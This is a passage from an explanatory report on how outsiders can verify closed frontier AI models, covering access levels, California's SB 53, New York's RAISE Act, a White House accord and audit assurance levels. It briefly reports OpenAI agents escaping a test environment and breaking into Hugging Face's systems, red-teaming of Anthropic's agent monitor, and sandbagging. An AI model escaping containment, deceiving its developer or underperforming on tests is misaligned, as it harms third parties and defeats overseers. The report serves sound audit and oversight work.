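# Outside Verification of Closed AI Models and the Legal Duty to Give Access

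## Closed AI models and the ways an outsider can examine them

A closed AI model is one whose weights, code and training records only its developer holds. Other people can use it through a chat application or an API, an interface that lets a customer's own program send text to the model and receive text back. The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. Outsiders can question such a model and read its answers but cannot look inside it, so most public statements about its safety rest on the developer's word. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model and test it on their own machines. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. Deeper access requires the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it, and the dispute is over who should get such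 access and how much.

### What a closed model consists of

The weights are a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model turns input text into useful output text. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer, so companies guard them. Training the model and running it each require code. When a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, further code called scaffolding passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. The system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's first message, with instructions on the model's role and conduct. Filters, or classifiers, are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block some of them. The training records cover the data, the methods and settings, copies of the model saved during training, and the results of internal tests.

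A user interacts with a closed model, its filters and its system prompt all at once. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that the company trained to refuse plainly malicious requests and also surrounded with automated monitors for suspicious activity. When such a model refuses a request, the cause might be the refusal training, a filter, the system prompt or a lack of knowledge about the subject. These causes can look identical from outside, although they differ greatly in how well they would withstand a determined attacker. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot study filters separately from the rest of the system.

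An auditor cannot learn much from the training data or a description of the training procedure without the trained model. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues give the example of a system that helps employers choose whom to hire. An auditor could not tell from the training data alone whether the system discriminates, because the same data can produce a discriminatory model or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it. A description of the training procedure has the same weakness, and it also reveals the most trade secrets. With the trained model, an auditor can test behaviour directly but cannot learn why the developer made particular choices.

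### What developers claim

Developers make roughly four types of claim about these models, and the evidence for each lies in a different place.

A capability score measures how well the model did on a set of tests, such as questions that someone trying to make biological weapons would have to answer. Developers then draw conclusions from the scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of concluding that a model "cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The score may be wrong because the developer made a mistake in running the test, and the conclusion may be wrong because the test measures little beyond textbook microbiology. Developers also make separate claims about safeguards, which concern how reliably refusal training and filters stop people from misusing whatever the model can do.

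Compliance claims are about the company more than the model. The claim is that a developer has done what it promised in its safety framework, the document that sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks. Some of these promises are loosely worded. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's policy as providing for evaluations "internally and by external parties as appropriate", and OpenAI's as providing for outside evaluation "when available and feasible". An auditor would find it hard to show that either company had broken such a promise. California's SB 53 makes large developers answerable for their published commitments, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance.

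Accounts of incidents are harder still for an outsider to check, because the event is over and its traces are in the developer's logs. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, sent people to OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers had six days to investigate seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The public got an outside account of the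 incident, but OpenAI controlled most of the evidence behind it.

### Verification, evaluation and who does them

Verification checks whether a stated claim is true. Evaluation is broader, and Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the word for any measurement or analysis of a model or the organisation behind it. Its frontier AI audits include both verification and evaluation. ("Frontier" models are the most capable current models, which the paper takes to mean those no more than a year behind the best.) Verification is limited to claims the developer has made, whereas in an open-ended evaluation the tester chooses the question and may find a danger the developer never mentioned. Verification alone is of little use when a company's claims are trivial, such as the paper's example, "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

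The Frontier Model Forum makes nearly the same distinction. It separates confirmation, in which outsiders re-run the developer's tests or review its methods and reasoning, from robustness work, in which they use their own methods. People use these terms more loosely in public debate. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* calls for "independent verification" but means a crash test of the products against limits set by government, which is evaluation by the definitions of Brundage and colleagues. It expressly does not mean an audit of whether a lab kept its word.

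Several kinds of people can examine a closed model. A developer's own staff know the model best and have a stake in its release. Testers whom the developer hires for extra expertise or capacity, a role the Forum calls supplementation, mostly help the company with its own assessment. A third-party auditor is a person or body outside the developer that checks its claims or compliance and reports a conclusion. A regulator can attach legal consequences to what it finds. Government testing institutes differ from regulators because they can test a model without having any power over the company that made it. For example, OpenAI has given the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its cyber capabilities and safeguards.

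*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators must exercise their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep assessing over time. Under this definition, an evaluator outside the company is not automatically independent. For example, a group might publish freely but still not qualify because its access could end next month.

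### The ladder of access

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies depth of access as a central difficulty in outside assessment, a field with little consensus on protocols or scope. Access ranges roughly from what any customer has to what only employees have.

| Kind of access | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the model any input and read the output |
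| Output probabilities; versions without filters | See how likely the model was to answer differently, and what it answers with safeguards off |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples, to bring out abilities it does not show when merely asked |
| White-box | Inspect and compute on the weights and internal states, and use them to search for failures |
| Documents, logs and staff interviews | Find out how the company built, tested and monitored the model, and whether it kept its promises |

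Cen and colleagues' *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. It treats this access as the minimum for an audit because the tester learns how the actual product behaves. But testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones will be revealing. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off).

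A language model writes by drawing each word or fragment of a word from a list of candidates, each with a probability. A tester who can see those probabilities can estimate how likely a rare bad answer is without waiting for it to appear. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an advantage over plain sampling. Versions without filters or refusal training, which developers call "helpful-only", remove much of the doubt about whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. If such a version still fails at a dangerous task, lack of skill is the more likely explanation. Fine-tuning is a stronger test of whether the model has the skill. With white-box access, the tester can also read the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes, and the gradients, which measure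 how a small change in an input or a weight would change the output. The tester can use gradients to search for a harmful prompt instead of guessing at one.

None of that lets an outsider examine the company itself. Brundage and colleagues list what an auditor might ask for, including system prompts, computing logs, board minutes, interviews with executives and casual conversations with employees. Companies have begun to allow some access of this kind. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first "embedded assessment" of a frontier developer's internal systems, in which outsiders get access like an employee's.

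These kinds of access form a ladder only loosely, since full access to the weights doesn't include documents, and documents alone don't let anyone test the model. Writers also disagree about the labels. "Grey-box" usually means anything between black-box and white-box access. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on dangerous capabilities, count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access or its near equivalent. Charnock and colleagues count a model's written-out reasoning as black-box, but Brundage and colleagues' glossary counts it as grey-box. An audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" is therefore unclear, and Casper and colleagues have good reason to ask that auditors state exactly what access they had. Auditors should also state how long they had it. Outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5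 in 2025, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the developer's system from scratch. Even output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, adds that tests can expose people's private data and that researchers risk being sued for breach of contract or copyright infringement. NTIA concludes that someone must vet researchers before they reach certain components, and must monitor and limit what they do there.

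### Who is admitted, and where the tests run

Registered access is open to people who have proved their identity and role and accepted set terms. The idea comes from genetics. In *Registered access*, Dyke, Linden and colleagues (2018) describe it as a middle option between open access, where data are free to everyone on the web, and controlled access, where researchers apply project by project and a committee often reviews their plans. Applicants prove who they are, declare that they meet the requirements and accept the terms of use, and receive permission according to their role, with no review of their project. An employer, or a colleague whose own employer has already vouched for them, can confirm that an applicant is a researcher, and other registered users can see who vouched for whom.

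OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber similarly gives security specialists more capable or permissive models than ordinary users get. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and, since September 1, 2026, log in with a hardware-backed passkey to keep their access. The programme is meant to help people defend software rather than check OpenAI's claims, but an audit scheme could admit testers in the same way.

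Existing programmes are clearest about who can be admitted. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing power. Nine stated who was eligible. Six did not state how long access would last, and between five and seven, depending on how strictly one reads the terms, did not state who was liable for its use. Both terms would matter to an auditor during a long test.

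Under hosted access, the model stays on a controlled machine and the auditor's tests run there. Casper and colleagues describe a strong form of this, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor may run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. According to them, the auditor can still use every white-box technique. A scheme can combine hosting with registration, which determines who may submit tests.

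Whoever controls the machine that runs a model has considerable influence over the tests. Adan and colleagues examined a 2025 exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document records Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues note that this does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation by itself.

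A test is reproducible if someone else can run it again from its record and get a result that agrees within stated error. The allowance for error matters because a model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. The Frontier Model Forum says that a faithful repeat may involve, among other things, the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a near-identical version of the model, and that these are often difficult to obtain. Small changes in wording or in the setting that controls randomness can change a score. Developers also replace their models frequently, so repeating a test a year later requires a snapshot, which is a preserved copy of the exact version with the settings needed to run it.

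### A claim to check

Suppose a developer states that its deployed model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in a million requests. Checking this claim about safeguards seems to require only black-box access, with which an outsider can send requests, read the answers and count the dangerous ones.

The outsider would first have to know what the developer counts as dangerous help, and who or what does the counting. One grader might count a vague outline of a poison's synthesis, while another might not. The word "requests" is even more ambiguous. If it covers all traffic, nearly all of it is recipes, homework and computer code, and the rate could stay below one in a million even if every determined attacker succeeded. If it covers only requests that seek dangerous help, the claim is far stronger. To check the first reading, the outsider needs the developer's usage logs or a fair sample of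 them, which raises the privacy problems that NTIA describes. To check the second, the outsider needs a set of hostile prompts that resembles what real attackers would try.

When a model gives harmful answers only very rarely, a few thousand harmless answers are almost no evidence of how often it does so, and plain sampling takes millions of requests. Charnock and colleagues note that usage limits on commercial models can keep testers from reaching statistically meaningful results. A tester who sends dangerous requests in bulk also looks like an attacker, and the developer may close the account. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions proposals for a safe harbour, a promise or rule that would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and suspensions.

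Because the claim is about the deployed model, it covers the weights, system prompt and filters together, and the developer can change any of them overnight. Testing a version without filters would help the outsider learn how much of the protection depends on them, but it would not measure the rate in the claim. The outsider needs some assurance that the system under test is the one customers use, and a record detailed enough for another person to repeat the count.

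There are four main views on who should check such claims and with what access. The first is that published self-reports backed by penalties are enough, which is close to the arrangement that Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes in California. Brundage and colleagues take a second view, that private auditors should have deep but secure access to non-public information. The third is that public authorities should be able to compel access. ARI (2026) proposes that the US government examine each covered developer and that only the government impose binding consequences. The fourth view, whose idea of independence resembles that of Adan and colleagues, is that researchers should be able to run and repeat the tests themselves without approval from the developer or the owner of the computers.

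## The view that published self-reports backed by penalties are enough

Supporters of disclosure want developers to publish how they manage severe risks, and want the government to punish them if they lie or break their commitments. They do not think the law needs to give outsiders a right to inspect the model. California and New York have passed laws of this kind. The Trump administration trusts companies more and relies on voluntary promises, with no penalty for breaking them.

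In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. He also credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments. The basic idea has fairly wide support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of a consensus among US states on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

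### How a disclosure law works

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025. Its text, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the law's duties fall on large frontier developers.

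The Act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition does not cover a hiring system that discriminates.

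A large developer first writes a safety framework, which must cover ten topics, including the capability levels that would count as dangerous, the safeguards for each, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using the model inside the company. The developer chooses the levels and the tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis of the bill, calls this "a very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no specific standards for what developers disclose. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risk, but the Act does not require the developer to use any.

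The developer then publishes the framework and has to follow it. When it releases a new model, it also publishes a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It sends California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. It may also change the framework, and even drop commitments, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

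The developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow, covering theft of weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if any of these leads to death or injury, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if it hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, would count only in that last category.

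A large developer can be penalised for failing to publish or file a required document, failing to report an incident, breaking its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that could owe it. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers are also forbidden to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

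A false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Sincere belief in the results of a careless test is therefore not enough. The exception does not cover breaches of the developer's framework, even those made by honest mistake.

Because the state sees mostly what the developer sends, the Act also protects employees who report problems. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to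 it. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. An earlier draft also protected contractors, but legislators removed them.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill. Amendments replaced much of its text with language similar to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so that a first violation can cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The law firm Wiley describes the final version in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

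| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025 | Final version signed March 2026; in force January 1, 2027 |
| Size thresholds | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for large developers | The same |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
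| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the final Act |

New York's office can write regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements, without waiting for the legislature, and that power could matter later.

### The argument for disclosure over audits

New York's RAISE Act illustrates Bailey's point about speed. Legislators passed it in June 2025, the governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Developers might have abandoned a testing method written into the original bill before the law required anyone to use it. A company, by contrast, can revise its framework in weeks. This is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes, but it is a weaker argument against audits, because an auditor could check whether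 a company followed its own current framework. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required such an audit every year.

Disclosure also gives the state a fairly clear wrong to punish. To penalise a company for releasing an unsafe model, an authority would have to prove how safe the model should have been, and experts disagree about that. Under SB 53 it can compare what the company wrote with what the company did. This works best when the promises are specific, and some current ones are not. Under the ban on misleading statements, the attorney general could also challenge a claim that is accurate but misleading. For example, a developer might truthfully report a tiny rate of dangerous answers because it had counted millions of requests for recipes.

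Supporters can also argue that there are too few auditors and too few agreed audit methods. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave this reason in an earlier analysis of the bill, when the draft delayed compulsory audits until 2030 so that "the nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow. Legislators later removed the audits. President Trump also told reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The shortage is real, but others have still asked for audits sooner. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026 with the open support of Anthropic and OpenAI (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Despite Trump's doubts about outside access, his administration has asked six companies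 to hire outside auditors.

Outside access also creates a security risk. Anyone who can reach a model's weights, or a detailed account of its weaknesses, could steal or leak them, and so could a hacker who took over that person's account. SB 53 limits access even to written summaries. State staff may see reports on internal use only if they have a specific need to know, and incident reports are exempt from public records requests because releasing them might endanger public safety. If a written summary needs such protection, access to the model itself needs much more. This argument is strongest against access to weights and internal systems, but it has little force against letting an auditor read test records on the company's premises or query a version of the model that the company hosts.

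Disclosure rules also add little work for companies that already disclose, which helps explain why SB 53 could pass. California's governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 passed the state senate by 37 votes to none, and Anthropic supported it, although several business groups remained opposed. Brookings observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, which puts competitors under the same rules without adding many new duties. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, see part of the law's value in what legislators may learn from it. They call it a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures", which suggests that legislators would do well to find out what developers do before deciding whether to demand more.

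### The White House accord

California's legislators did not think voluntary disclosure was enough. In SB 53's findings, they acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks, but said that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The federal government has instead favored voluntary cooperation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An executive order in June 2026 had already taken this approach. It let companies give security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models but gave the agencies no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

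On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its terms. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls operate as intended, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether they work. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes any problems.

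The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to the text, though, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The original commitments had no dates, but on December 3 the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by that date to review compliance.

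These commitments don't specify what the auditor may see. A company could offer its weights, logs and interviews with staff, or only a folder of documents, and either would be consistent with having hired an auditor. The scope of the audit is also unclear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. Under the White House statement of December 3, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the company hires an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the model itself. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Companies must also hire them a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so some auditors may start without a settled standard.

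The accord asks for an outside check, but a company that never hired an auditor would face no penalty under it. California's SB 53 does not require an outside check, but it makes a company liable for breaking its own safety framework. A company that had promised in its framework to hire an auditor might therefore face a penalty if it did not.

### Whether anyone outside could tell

One objection is that a penalty for false reports deters nobody if no outsider can tell which reports are false. Under SB 53, the developer chooses the tests, runs them, summarises the results and decides what to redact. The attorney general can compare the developer's documents with one another, but the Act provides no routine inspection of the model or the records behind the documents. ARI is right that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The legislature adopted the disclosure and incident reporting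 recommended in the expert report that California commissioned before the law, but not the "third-party validation of risk self-assessments" that PYMNTS lists among the report's principles.

Supporters can reply that the people best placed to catch a false report already work at the company. Engineers who ran a test know whether the published summary is honest, and SB 53 protects those whose job is to address catastrophic risk if they tell the attorney general. An executive considering a misleading report therefore has to worry that a colleague will disclose the truth. The company must also keep the unredacted documents for five years, so it cannot lawfully destroy them during that time if someone becomes suspicious. Publication also lets customers and researchers compare a company's claims with how its product behaves.

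Insiders sometimes know about a problem before the public does. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity for months before the Hugging Face break-in, but the public learned of those concerns only afterward. An employee with a similar concern would also have to judge whether it amounted to a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act before relying on SB 53's protection. The case for relying on whistleblowers is even weaker in New York, because MultiState reports that the final RAISE Act left out whistleblower protections along with third-party audits.

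Some supporters reply more modestly that disclosure is only where regulation should begin. Bailey's phrase "starting point" allows for further measures, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said of the accord, "this is a start". This reply is reasonable, but it means accepting that self-reports may not be enough on their own.

Whistleblowers are also much better at exposing lies than mistakes. Suppose a developer's biological weapons test measures little beyond textbook knowledge, and everyone involved believes the reassuring result. If the conclusion is wrong, no employee knows of anything to report, and the good-faith exception may well protect the company. Someone with different assumptions would have to examine the tests to find the error before an incident revealed it, and neither state's law requires a developer to give such a person access.

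## The view that private auditors should check developers from the inside

Brundage and colleagues propose a new profession to look for such errors. Private auditors would read a company's unpublished records, test its models and publish a conclusion that outsiders could rely on. The precedent is financial auditing, in which accountants read a company's private books and tell investors whether its published accounts are fair. They argue that disclosure alone is not enough, because many details that matter for safety are rightly confidential and only an expert can interpret them.

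Proponents would leave most of the auditing to private companies and nonprofits. Governments struggle to match the industry's salaries and keep up with new models, and they will already hold a lot of power over AI through regulation and national security policy. Public bodies would instead set minimum requirements for auditors, accredit them and punish negligent ones.

The proposed audits cover more than the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses. They also cover misuse in general, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence. In each area, the auditor would verify the company's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

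### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor could be right about one model and still give the public a false impression of the company.

A developer usually runs many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship product may miss a riskier one. And if the developer loosens a filter or connects a new tool after the audit, the findings may no longer apply to what customers use.

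Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model might refuse a dangerous request in a chat but carry it out when agent software splits the work into harmless-looking steps. Lastly, a company might protect its public API well but leave its weights poorly secured. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the filters the auditor had tested. Thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier companies.

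The auditors would examine models, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters because a company that cannot account for its chips may have trained a model the auditors don't know about. Examining governance, meaning who decides what and under what pressures, helps the auditors judge how far to trust the company's documents. For example, a risk assessment deserves less trust if its author was under pressure to approve a release by a deadline.

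The case for looking beyond the model is convincing, but doing so makes the auditor's job much harder to define. Nobody has a standard method for combining test scores, chip records and staff interviews into one judgement about a company. Auditors also need standards to measure the company against, and Brundage and colleagues concede that current laws contain few substantive ones. A company could faithfully follow a weak safety framework and still get a clean report.

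### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in it. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

The lowest level, AAL-1, offers limited assurance about one system. The auditor gets API access to several versions of the model, with the filters on or off, and can see output probabilities and the model's written-out reasoning. The company also supplies an overview of its safeguards, an organisation chart, some internal documents and interviews with a few key staff. The auditor largely accepts what the company says, including about training. The auditor could justifiably conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing through an API turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor might well miss an ability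 that takes skill to bring out, or a gap between the company's paperwork and what its staff actually do. Under some standards in other industries, this would not count as an audit. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk was among the first at this level.

AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months and extends to the company's wider practices. The auditor can see part of the model's internals, can switch off every safeguard, and sees samples of training and testing logs, as well as records of past incidents and the company's computing use. The company also hands over its unredacted safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. The auditor re-runs a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the model under test matches the one in use, and looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor also interviews staff in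 several departments to help establish whether decisions follow the written procedure. This could justify concluding that the company's test results are reliable and that it followed its release procedure for a particular model. The auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, and would probably miss secret training runs and careful fraud.

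At AAL-3, the high-assurance level, the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditors have white-box access to all models, can read the training data and internal messages about safety, and review big decisions as the company makes them. They could conclude, for example, that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. That conclusion would still depend on the monitoring equipment working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Someone who believed the company would take any chance to cheat could reasonably reject the result when the stakes were very high.

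AAL-4, very high assurance, should hold up even against a well-funded and determined cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. They would rely on tamper-evident logs and on attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed record of the program and data it is running, rather than on the company's word. Whistleblowers could earn a bounty for revealing hidden computing power. The auditors could then conclude that a company had kept to an agreed restriction, such as a ban on training a model for certain dangerous skills. They would have to assume only that well-studied cryptography has no unknown weakness and that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat. Brundage and colleagues take this standard from arms control, and think that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement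 on AI safety.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Feasibility, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 | Years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

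The forecast dates for the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depended on large investments beginning soon. At the time, AAL-3 looked very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even AAL-2 would cost little compared with the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large" under SB 53.

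Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 mainly catch mistakes and carelessness. Catching most deliberate deception would take AAL-3 or AAL-4, so a clean report at the lower levels should not reassure anyone who suspects a developer of lying. Whistleblowers have nearly the opposite strengths to these lower-level audits, which is a good reason to have both audits and whistleblowers. If the companies that hire auditors under the White House accord named a level, the public would have some idea of how far to trust the results.

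### When a finding expires

A finding can become misleading within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changed materially, the finding would lapse or drop to a lower status until the auditor had reviewed it. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model is safe to offer to the public because a filter blocks questions about making pathogens. If the developer later relaxes the filter, the conclusion no longer holds, even though the model has not changed.

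Different findings would need checking at different intervals. An auditor might review the company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, but examine new releases and serious incidents as they occurred. Automated monitoring would track changes in how the API behaves.

The hard part is deciding which changes are material. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, but AI auditors have not agreed on any. If every small update cancelled a finding, most findings would be out of date most of the time, but if only large updates did, a developer could greatly change the audited system through a series of small ones. The auditor also has to find out about the changes. AAL-1 includes no continuous monitoring, so a finding at that level would need a fixed end date or a developer that reliably reported its changes.

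### Whether auditors will please the companies that pay them

When a developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. An auditor that writes a harsh report could lose next year's contract, and other developers might hear about it and hire someone gentler. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in pollution audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India.

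Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant hired its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and take readings. The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report. Even so, plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

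The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for a randomly selected group of about half of 473 plants. In 2009 and 2010, those plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers randomly assigned. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work at an average plant. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

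Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system and found the auditors' reports badly wrong. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

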